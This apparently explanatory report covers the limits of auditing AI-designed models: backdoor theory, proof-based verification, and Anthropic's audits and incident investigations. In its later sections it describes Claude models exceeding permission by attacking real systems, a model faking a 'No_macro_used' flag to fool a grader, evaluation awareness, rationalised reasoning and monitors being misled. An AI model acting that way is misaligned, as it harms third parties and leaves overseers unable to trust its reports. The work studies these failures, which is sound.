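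Repeating the audit raises the detection rate only if the auditor finds different flaws on different runs. If an average of 22.2 per cent means that every flaw turns up in about one run in five, five independent runs would catch a given flaw 71 per cent of the time. Repetition achieves nothing, however, if the auditor always finds the same fifth of the flaws and never finds the rest. AuditBench's results lay somewhere in between. With plain chat, for instance, the agent nearly always found the excessive concern for animals but usually missed the deference to mistaken users. Changing the tools or the auditing model is more likely to help than running the same agent again, as long as the new auditor misses different flaws.

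#### Five generations of models

The risk grows when each model helps to build the next. Suppose that each generation has a 10 per cent chance of acquiring a new flaw, independently of the others, and that the company removes every flaw its audit catches. At a detection rate of 22.2 per cent, the chance that a given generation acquires a flaw that passes unseen is 0.10 × 0.778 = 0.0778. Over five generations, the chance of at least one such flaw is

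1 − (1 − 0.0778)⁵ ≈ 0.33

With no audits the figure would be 41 per cent, so five rounds of weak auditing make only a modest difference. At a detection rate of 86.6 per cent, the figure falls to 6.5 per cent.

Real development could turn out better or worse than this. A flaw that survives from one generation to the next gives later auditors more chances to find it. If each audit were an independent attempt, a flaw from the first generation would escape all five only 29 per cent of the time. But auditors who compare each model with its predecessor would not get these extra chances, because the flaw would be in both models. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that flaws are not independent. A model that secretly sabotages research could make flaws in its successor more likely and harder to detect.

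### A reliable detector or another layer

In April 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic aimed to use interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and that he would "bet strongly" on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He worried that very powerful AI might arrive first, perhaps in 2026 or 2027. He thought it too early for governments to mandate such scans, because it wasn't clear what a law should require of companies.

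Neel Nanda argued in the same year that interpretability will not reliably find deception but does add a useful layer of protection. His view doesn't seem to have changed much since. When Cammarata claimed in October 2026 that most neurons are already readable, Nanda thought this made little difference overall.

The two positions are closer than they first appear, because Amodei also expected developers to use brain scans together with other methods. They differ mainly on how high the detection rate can go. Detecting "most" problems could mean a rate just above 50 per cent, which in the example would leave a 5 per cent chance of a flaw after a clean result. Cutting that chance to 1 per cent would take a detection rate of about 91 per cent, and cutting it to 0.1 per cent would take about 99 per cent. AuditBench's agents fell far short of these rates on models with the stronger training against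 confession and behaviours learned from conversations. Those models are probably the closest of the 56 to the deceptive systems Nanda has in mind. The agent was a small model with fairly crude tools, so its results are weak evidence of what will be possible in 2030, but they favour Nanda's view of what a company can rely on now.

A second check adds more to an audit when it catches flaws that the first misses. Suppose that ordinary testing finds half of all flaws and inspection finds 22.2 per cent, with no false alarms and the same 10 per cent starting risk. If inspection catches only flaws that testing would have caught anyway, the chance of a flaw after two clean results is 5.3 per cent, the same as with testing alone. If the two methods catch flaws independently, the chance is 4.1 per cent. If inspection catches only flaws that testing misses, it is 3.0 per cent. Similarly, Denamganaï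 says of monitoring that reading a model's activations can beat reading its transcripts only on questions the transcripts don't settle. A company choosing audit tools should therefore ask what each one finds that the others miss, because a tool's overall success rate doesn't show this.

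## What can be proved about a model built by another model

If an audit can miss flaws, a clean result doesn't rule them out. A mathematical proof that a model lacks a certain flaw would rule that flaw out, provided the proof's assumptions were true. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but a simple program can check one by confirming that each step follows from earlier ones. An engineer could therefore accept a valid proof from the AI system that designed the model without trusting that system.

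### A machine that changes itself only after a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, applied this standard to a program that can rewrite any part of itself. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows of its environment, and its utility:

u = expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life

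The searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now would give a higher u than keeping the present program. Keeping the present program includes the option of searching longer and finding something better, so the machine switches only if it has proved that waiting isn't worthwhile. The searcher can add only axioms and valid inferences to a proof, which prevents false steps.

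Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement, however large, whose value it can't prove. The axioms are a bigger problem in practice, because for the chatbot they would have to describe how people phrase their mistakes and formally define a polite correction, and nobody knows how to do either. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids the difficulty by replacing proof with testing.

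### The Löbian obstacle

Even with perfect axioms, a system that requires proof before approving a successor has trouble approving one as capable as itself. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) calls this the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb.

Suppose a parent system reasons in a formal theory T, a fixed set of axioms and rules that includes arithmetic. It takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. Write □φ for "T proves φ". The parent would like to reason as follows:

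1. If the successor takes an action b, then □(b is safe), because the successor acts only on proofs.
2. If □(b is safe), then b is safe.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will be safe.

The parent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code, but it can't prove step 2 for actions it hasn't examined. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "□φ implies φ", then T proves φ. The parent can therefore prove step 2 only for actions that T can already prove safe.

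If T could prove "if T proves φ, then φ" for every statement φ, it could prove it for the false statement 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove 0 = 1, and from that every other statement. A consistent T therefore can't prove that all its own theorems are true, and the parent can't prove the same of a successor that uses T.

The parent could check each of the successor's actions separately, but then it would have to do the successor's thinking itself. Alternatively, each successor could use a weaker theory than its parent. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same axiom about T₁, and so on. A system that uses T₅ can approve one that uses T₄, but the fifth successor uses T₀ and can't approve another copy of itself. Each successor can also prove less than its parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offer technical ways to avoid this decline, but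 say that these only partly resolve the underlying puzzle.

A system can also give up certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would approve successors like themselves, but Demski and colleagues sketch results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. The parent then has to accept some chance of being wrong, as an engineer who relies on an audit does.

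The Löbian obstacle prevents a system from proving, in its own theory, that it can trust all the future conclusions of an equally strong system. It does not prevent anyone from proving a particular fact about a particular network, and it is no objection to ordinary engineering, in which people accept evidence.

### Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

A different theorem limits what inspection can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key that it can use to alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model reverses its decision. The paper proves that the company can do this without the bank having any practical way to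 discover it.

Here, a "practical" method is any method whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Like much of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for all such methods.

| Version | Models | What the inspector has | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Any classifier | Answers to any questions put to the model | Secure digital signatures exist |
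| White-box | Random Fourier features | The weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training | A problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard |
| White-box | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | The same | A problem called sparse PCA is hard |

The black-box version covers far more models. Even an inspector who can query both the original and altered models can't find an input on which their outputs differ. But this version doesn't protect the company from an inspector who reads the weights.

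The white-box result covers an inspector who has the complete model, but it applies only to two simple kinds of model. Both pass the input through a layer of random calculations and then learn how to combine the results. The inspector does no better than chance at telling a backdoored version from a clean one, so the detection rate is almost equal to the false-alarm rate. A clean result therefore barely changes the probability of a backdoor. If that probability was 10 per cent before the inspection, it is still about 10 per cent afterwards, however sophisticated the tools.

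Nobody has proved the white-box result for transformers trained in the usual way, so the theorem doesn't show that the engineer's chatbot could contain such a backdoor. But it rules out a general guarantee that good enough interpretability tools will find every backdoor in every model. The theorem also assumes that the trainer hides the backdoor on purpose, and an agent that makes an honest mistake has no reason to produce anything so well concealed.

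In the white-box version, the company can use the agreed algorithm and the client's own data, and tamper only with the random numbers used in training. The client could therefore supply those numbers and demand proof that the company ran the algorithm correctly. When retraining takes little compute, an engineer could get similar protection by rerunning the agent's script on a trusted machine with fresh random numbers, provided the script and the data are sound. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open the harder case in which the client also depends on the trainer's expertise, as anyone does who asks an AI agent to invent a training method.

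Further training doesn't reliably remove backdoors either. Goldwasser and colleagues show that their black-box backdoors can survive it, but they didn't establish whether their white-box ones can.

An AI system that only writes another model's training data may be less able to hide backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted this way lack cryptographic protection. Even so, such backdoors may still be hard to find with current tools.

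### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A client might be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands without first checking for germs.

Their starting point is an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts whole numbers and keeps only the last digit, but gives wrong answers on some inputs. To add 7 and 5, the user picks a random digit, say 4, and asks three other questions:

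7 + 4 → 1, 5 − 4 → 1, 1 + 1 → 2

The answer, 2, is the last digit of 12. The program never added 7 and 5 directly, so an attacker who had corrupted only that sum would not have changed the answer.

Any of the three questions can also get a wrong answer. In a larger version of the example, with many more possible numbers and random errors on 15 per cent of inputs, all three answers would be right about 0.85³ = 61 per cent of the time. If the user repeated the process 101 times with new random numbers and took the most common answer, that answer would be right about 99 per cent of the time.

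A backdoored model resembles this program because it must be accurate on most inputs to pass the client's tests. The client can therefore replace a suspicious question with several random ones and combine the answers. But this works only if a pattern connects the right answers to different questions, as in addition. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove their results for problems whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees.

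The client has to assume something about the problem but nothing about the model, which is useful when an untrusted system built it. The method also doesn't require access to the weights. But the engineer can't use it on a chatbot, because no known formula relates the right reply about the Great Wall to the right replies to a set of random questions. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work on real models.

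### When a defender can recognise the trigger

An inspector who can't find a backdoor in advance might still recognise its trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a normal function f, which answers yes or no, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
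3. The attacker writes a backdoored function f* that gives the wrong answer on x* and differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must decide which.

The defender can read the whole function. The trigger must be random, because an attacker who could choose it freely could make the two cases impossible to tell apart.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's success depends on how flexible the functions are. Flexibility is usually measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions of this kind can give every possible combination of answers. The defender's chance of failure is roughly proportional to ε times this number. With a VC dimension of 1,000, a backdoor that affects one input in a million gives a product of 0.001, so the defender nearly always wins. The defender trains new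 functions on small random samples of the suspect's answers, which probably don't include the trigger, and checks whether most of these functions agree with the suspect about the input in question.

Real defenders have limited time, so they need an efficient defence. Christiano and colleagues prove that one exists for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. But they also prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that none exists for Boolean circuits in general, because an attacker can scramble a circuit so thoroughly that reading it doesn't help the defender.

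Decision trees are a case between these extremes in which looking inside can help. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. With random inputs, each test halves the number that continue along a given path, so one input in 2²⁰, or about a million, reaches a particular leaf 20 tests deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about one in 1,000 random inputs will reach leaves at that depth or below.

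Suppose a backdoor changes fewer than one input in a trillion. If the trigger x* reached its leaf in fewer than 20 questions in both the normal tree and the backdoored one, at most 38 answers would determine both results. The backdoor would then change every input with the same answers, which is at least one input in 2³⁸ (about 275 billion). That exceeds the one-in-a-trillion limit, so x* must need 20 or more questions in at least one tree. A random trigger rarely needs that many in the normal tree, so it nearly always does in the backdoored one. The defender only has to count the questions and reject inputs that need 20 or more.

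Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function reached its answer. They hope that something similar could catch a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is in training, by spotting the calculation it uses to detect this. They have few examples, and one shows how a simple approach can fail. It is a logical formula with a backdoor in which every step receives only ordinary-looking inputs, even when the trigger is present, so an inspector who looked for unusual activity one component at a time would miss it.

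The game also differs from real training. When a model learns to deceive, nobody picks its trigger at random, so a proof that relies on random triggers doesn't directly apply. But developers can examine the training data and process, which the defender in the game never sees. A defender who had the attacker's original materials could easily find the trigger in the scrambled circuit, so a company that lets an AI agent build a model has good reason to keep everything the agent used.

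### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

These theorems don't prevent anyone from proving useful things about a network that nobody has tried to obscure. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. There are

64 × 64 × 64 × 64 = 16,777,216

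possible inputs. The simplest proof of a model's accuracy is to run it on all of them, which gives an average of 99.92 per cent. This would be hopeless for a chatbot. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible messages of just 100 tokens.

Gross and colleagues therefore worked out how the models find the largest number. Each model gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one smaller, and then copies the numbers in proportion to the attention they receive. For the input 12, 50, 7 and 49, about 77 per cent of the attention goes to 50 and nearly all the rest to 49, so the model answers 50.

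Knowing the design of these models allows a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues show that a model must be right about (12, 50, 7, 49) if it is right about certain simpler inputs, such as (12, 50, 12, 49) and (7, 50, 7, 49). Each simpler input contains only the largest number, the last number and at most one other, so the proof has to cover at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations, multiplied by a small factor for repeated numbers.

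Gross and colleagues shortened the proof further by using their account of the mechanism to consider only two numbers at a time. This reduces the count to 64² = 4,096, again multiplied by a small factor.

| Numbers considered together | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy | Inputs that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four (every input) | about 141 trillion | 99.92% | about 13,000 |
| Three | about 34 million | 95.31% | about 787,000 |
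| Two | about 2 million | 70.2% | about 5 million |

The models are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee weakens because a proof must assume the worst about anything it leaves out. Suppose two parts of a model affect how far the right answer scores above the next-best answer. On one input they contribute +3 and −1, and on another −1 and +3, so the right answer leads by 2 both times. A proof that considers each part separately must allow for −1 from both, a total of −2, and can't certify either answer.

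Understanding the model better recovers some of the loss. Gross and colleagues raised the guarantee in the last row from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent, with about the same amount of computing, by separating the average effect of a component from its variation. Guarantees also tended to be stronger for models that matched the simplified explanation more closely.

A compact proof can therefore serve as a test of an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to assess explanations from any source by how strong a guarantee they support and how much work they save. This test is more demanding than checking whether an explanation sounds right or fits a few experiments. An investigator agent could propose thousands of explanations, and a trusted program could calculate the guarantee each one supports.

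But the guarantee is about average accuracy, so it gives little protection against a backdoor with a rare trigger. A proof of 95.31 per cent accuracy leaves room for 787,000 wrong answers, and one is enough for a backdoor. Someone also has to define a correct answer, which is easy when the task is to find the largest of four numbers and very hard when it is to correct someone politely.

In large models, the error a proof must allow for can also grow rapidly, which Gross and colleagues consider a key challenge. Small parts of a network often have no pattern that anyone can describe, so a proof may have to assume that their effects always combine in the worst way. An error that could grow by half at each of 40 layers might then end up 11 million times larger, even if the effects mostly cancelled out in practice. Even in their small transformers, simplifying three matrices separately was enough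 to make the guarantee worthless. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens.

### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group where Christiano and Hilton did the work on backdoor defence, is pursuing such estimates. In Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, the aim is to calculate how often a model would do something catastrophic without waiting for it to happen in a test. Let M be the model, D a distribution of inputs, and C a detector that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. The quantity of interest is

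P(catastrophe) = average of C(M(x)) over inputs x from D

The obvious method is to try many inputs and count the catastrophes, but it tells the inspector little about events much rarer than one in the number of trials. ARC gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

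Direct testing would take about 10¹⁸ trials, but an inspector who understood the structure could estimate each condition separately, with about three million trials in total.

The saving depends on the conditions being independent. If a hidden trigger caused all three to occur together whenever one did, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. An explanation that left out the trigger would give a precise, reassuring and wrong answer. A proof differs mainly in that it would have had to rule out the connection.

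ARC doesn't expect people to read these explanations. An explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, as long as an algorithm can use it. ARC hopes to build it during training, using an amount of computing comparable to the training itself. Its standard is that, for any network, an estimate should be at least as accurate as testing with the same amount of computing. It expects to do much better on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

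So far, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has met this standard only in limited cases. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* deals with simple networks whose weights are still random. The method starts with the statistical distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, without running the network on any particular input. For example, if the value entering a ReLU unit follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the unit's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The method does such calculations for whole layers, tracks the main departures from a normal distribution, and passes the result to the next layer.

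For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare events, sometimes estimating probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30 per cent with about the computation needed for N samples. But it often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers hadn't optimised the program for their hardware.

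Random networks have learned nothing, so they can't contain the kind of behaviour an inspector is looking for. Training creates patterns that the present method doesn't track, and ARC expects handling them to be much more difficult. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) tested several ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs in small trained transformers with one to four layers. Its motivating example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director calls the wider programme "an ambitious bet". If it succeeds, an engineer could estimate the risk from a trigger that no test had set off, but nobody can yet do this for a model the size of a chatbot.

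## What inspection has found in frontier models

AI companies can't wait for proofs before they release a model, so they inspect it with the imperfect tools they have. Anthropic has described two such efforts in detail, an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and an investigation of incidents in which Claude models entered real computer systems without permission. Nobody had planted a fault in these models, so the researchers had no known answer to compare their results with and had to check one method's findings with another method.

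### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

One of Anthropic's safety tests measures whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he is about to retire it and is having an affair. In one transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test. But their natural language autoencoder (NLA), which translates activations into sentences, produced "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the model did represent the scenario as a test, its restraint is weaker evidence of how it would treat a real engineer.

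To see how common this was, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA explain the activation at each one. They flagged a transcript if a language model judged that any of the explanations referred to a test. The method flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model's written reasoning never mentioned a test.

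The researchers also tried the method on 50 internal transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It flagged two, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. This control is important because the rule magnifies small errors. If each explanation has an independent probability q of being a false alarm, then

chance of flagging an ordinary transcript = 1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand, and their grades matched the language model's on 97 per cent. If 3 per cent of explanations produced false alarms, the method would flag 78 per cent of ordinary transcripts. It flagged only 4 per cent of a sample of 50, so the false alarm rate is probably closer to one in a thousand explanations. But because the sample is small, the true share of ordinary transcripts flagged could be as high as 14 per cent. If the method flags just over 5 per cent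 of the transcripts from an evaluation, that is therefore weak evidence that the model being evaluated recognised a test.

The method can also miss a belief that the model states outright. On the blackmail test, the model wrote about being tested more often than the NLA detected that belief. The remark took up a small part of a response thousands of tokens long, so a random sample of tokens could easily miss it. Even the explanations for tokens next to the remark didn't mention a test.

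The researchers checked the NLA's readings by trying to make the model's belief stronger or weaker. In one experiment, they steered the model using a direction found by comparing a prompt about being tested with a similar prompt that didn't mention it. Steering towards this direction raised the NLA's readings on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away from it lowered them. In another experiment, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab. The readings fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

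Both checks support the NLA, but neither is conclusive. Steering changes the activations that the NLA reads, so the NLA might respond to the added direction regardless of how the model processed it. Rewriting the prompt avoids this problem, but making it look less like an exam also leaves fewer exam-like features for the NLA to describe.

The researchers prefer using the NLA to asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test, because a deceptive model might lie and because the question gives the model a chance to put together clues it hadn't connected while acting.

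#### Faults traced to their causes

The audit's clearest success involved a fault in the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, and still did so when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The NLA's explanations had referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. In all five transcripts the researchers examined, each with a different language, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language.

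The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers still in the original language, which would teach a model to look for signs of a user's "real" language. They later found such examples in the training data. An AI agent preparing training data could easily make the same mistake. The NLA supplied a good hypothesis, but the researchers needed the data to confirm it, and they already knew from the model's strange replies that something was wrong.

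In another case, researchers examined whether Opus 4.6 had intended to deceive. They asked it to solve a sum with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model was told to report results accurately, but it answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

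They checked this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to an answer. A feature for numbers ending in 91 had outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. The graph supports the explanation of where 491 came from, but it doesn't show whether the model meant to mislead the user.

A later audit examined Claude Mythos Preview. The model broke an instruction not to use macros, then added a variable called "No_macro_used" to its code and set it to "True". The NLA's explanations described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, but none of this reasoning appeared in the model's output. Anyone reading the code could have seen that the label was false, but only the NLA's explanations suggested why the model had added it.

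### Break-ins during security tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In each exercise, a model had to find secret information belonging to a fictional target. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. The models also ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking.

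| Model | What it did | How it described its targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Part of a simulated internet |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped when it recognised a real company | Part of a replica of the internet, until near the end |
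| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional one, took user data and deleted an account | Real, but included in the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered a third party's machine after failing to end an impossible task | Set up for the exercise |

Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents in July, after an AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, and the company found the fourth incident in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

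METR agreed to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with it. An outside check is valuable because Anthropic was judging its own products. Anthropic also relied heavily on language models to grade the evidence, and its researchers could not check every grade by hand.

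In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed they were attacking simulated targets. By September it thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

### Reconstructing what a model believed

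The investigators began with the models' written reasoning. Over nearly 1,900 actions, Mythos 5 regularly described its surroundings as a simulation. At one point it wrote that a website's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet", but one action later it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it treated them as part of the exercise.

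The researchers tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence by showing each tool output to a separate copy of the model without the rest of the transcript. These copies judged that 79 per cent of the outputs probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly identified the evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of cases. It attributed the evidence to the simulation in 72 per cent of cases and ignored the question in 27 per cent.

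The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the copies had to answer a question that the original model was free to ignore. But even excluding the cases it ignored, the original called the evidence real less than 2 per cent of the time. Its prompt also denied any internet access, which gave it some reason for doubt. The contrast shows that context strongly affected how the model interpreted the evidence, but not that the written reasoning was insincere.

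The internal research model had a similar but smaller bias. Copies of the model classified 66 per cent of the evidence as real when shown it in isolation, compared with 31 per cent for the model itself when reasoning about the question.

#### Follow-up questions

The researchers also stopped the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, about 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package. An auditor who asked at only one point could therefore have been badly misled.

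The answers also depended on who the model thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27 per cent when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't see. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it switched to complete certainty that the environment was simulated in 56 per cent of cases, and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent.

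#### Replaying an edited transcript

In resampling, the researchers change something in the transcript, let the model continue from that point many times, and measure whether it acts differently. This doesn't rely on the model's account of itself. In one experiment, just before the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, they added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it continued its attack in about 45 per cent of runs with or without those signs.

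When the researchers inserted a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90 per cent of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 per cent if it came three turns earlier. The researchers suspect that the model tended to continue a plan because it had already started it.

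Resampling suggested a different explanation for Opus 4.7, which had already recognised that its target was a real company. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to its behaviour. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate of action against the company from about 69 to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining actions involved only reading. A more forceful note from the operator stopped the actions entirely. The model's behaviour seems to have depended on whether it thought it had permission, which a general test of "harmfulness" would probably miss.

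### What the internal evidence added

The researchers next compared Mythos 5's statements with its activations. Besides NLAs, they used the template lens (T-lens), which scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word. When the model described the environment as simulated, signals for words such as "probably" and "perhaps", which it had not written, appeared at 11.6 per cent of tokens, compared with 8.2 per cent in a matched control.

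The NLA's explanations revealed a similar discrepancy. In 44 (19 per cent) of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated, the explanations indicated that it was real. In one case, the model wrote that it had reached a simulated checkout page for the payments company Stripe, while the explanation described a real one.

Anthropic concludes that this evidence only "weakly" suggests a gap between Mythos 5's statements and its internal state, which seems appropriately cautious. Researchers normally build an NLA from copies of the target model, and copies of Mythos 5 that saw the evidence out of context usually judged it to be real. The NLA may have made the same judgement itself from traces of the Stripe page in the activation. However, the NLA found no unstated belief in the internal research model's reasoning that the environment was real, which counts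 against this possibility. Running the Mythos 5 NLA on a properly isolated exercise would be a better test, because it would show how often the tool describes simulated pages as real.

The NLA's explanations also suggested that Mythos 5 was sometimes making excuses. Of the 2,430 answers that denied any real harm, 103 (4 per cent) had explanations that consistently described a rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, so the explanations may only describe that text.

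The researchers asked the internal research model whether it would go ahead if it knew that a target was real, and it answered no in 225 of 300 responses. In 210 of those 225, it continued the task anyway, usually because it insisted that the target was simulated. The NLA consistently indicated a rationalisation in 10 of those 210 responses, but never in responses where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped.

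The strength of this comparison depends on how many responses were of the second kind. If there were only the 15 left over from the 225, there would be no rationalisations among them about half the time, even if both kinds of response had the same rate. The finding is interesting but too weak to show that the model knew better.

Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about resampling and interpretability, whose results depend on implementation details. But experience doesn't make a method accurate, and relying on written reasoning misled the company in July. For Mythos 5, resampling provided the most useful evidence, because it showed that a large change in what the model said had almost no effect on what it did.

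### What the audits and monitors missed

The audits before release had not revealed faults this serious in Anthropic's models. Anthropic had seen milder versions, such as Mythos Preview searching for users' credentials during a task. But it had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within the permitted scope. Better interpretability tools alone might not have helped, because they read a model's activations only on the inputs auditors think to try.

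A monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning would probably have missed the incident as well. When Anthropic ran one on the transcript, it flagged about 1 per cent of actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution, though. The monitor caught the internal research model only because that model wrote about the harm it had caused. A company could run a monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate when the results differ, although this would produce more false alarms.

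Simpler safeguards would have stopped the attacks. The classifiers that block hacking in Anthropic's released models flagged more than 40 per cent of turns in each of the three main transcripts. Anthropic doesn't use them in such evaluations because they would also block the hacking that the exercise requires. The classifiers can detect an attack, but they don't show whether the model thinks it has permission.

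### Tracing the behaviour to training

The investigation identified a decision that probably contributed to Mythos 5's biased reasoning, though it found no single cause. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model. The first version's training included tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately, where only accepting failure earned a reward. The second version's training left out these tasks and penalised unnecessary questions to the user. This version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much easier to use, so Anthropic chose it for release.

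Anthropic now thinks leaving out these exercises was a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a version from midway through training and trained it with more exercises of this kind. That version averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

The engineer with the new chatbot faced a similar problem. The two versions got similar scores, one was more pleasant to use, and the tests missed an important difference. Model diffing is designed for such comparisons, but nobody knows whether it would have found this difference.

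None of these investigations specifically tested whether inspection works on AI-designed models. The tools can read a model's activations no matter who designed its training, so they would have the same weaknesses on AI-designed models, and investigators would still need to check one method against another. An AI agent that chose between the two versions of Mythos 5 by their scores and users' preferences could easily have made the same choice.

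The investigators already knew which actions had caused harm and could work backwards from particular points in a transcript. Someone deciding whether to accept a successor has no such incident to work from. Anthropic also had long experience with Claude and knew in detail how it had trained the models, while an AI system might invent a training method that its human reviewers don't understand. None of the known causes was a flaw that a designing system had introduced, so these cases don't show how often inspection would detect one.

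In a more directly relevant experiment, Anthropic trained a variant of Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking, then placed it in a simplified simulation of the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The variant carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models did. If a designing system writes tests that reward cheating, the resulting model may learn far more harmful behaviour than cheating on tests.

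#### The UK AI Security Institute incident

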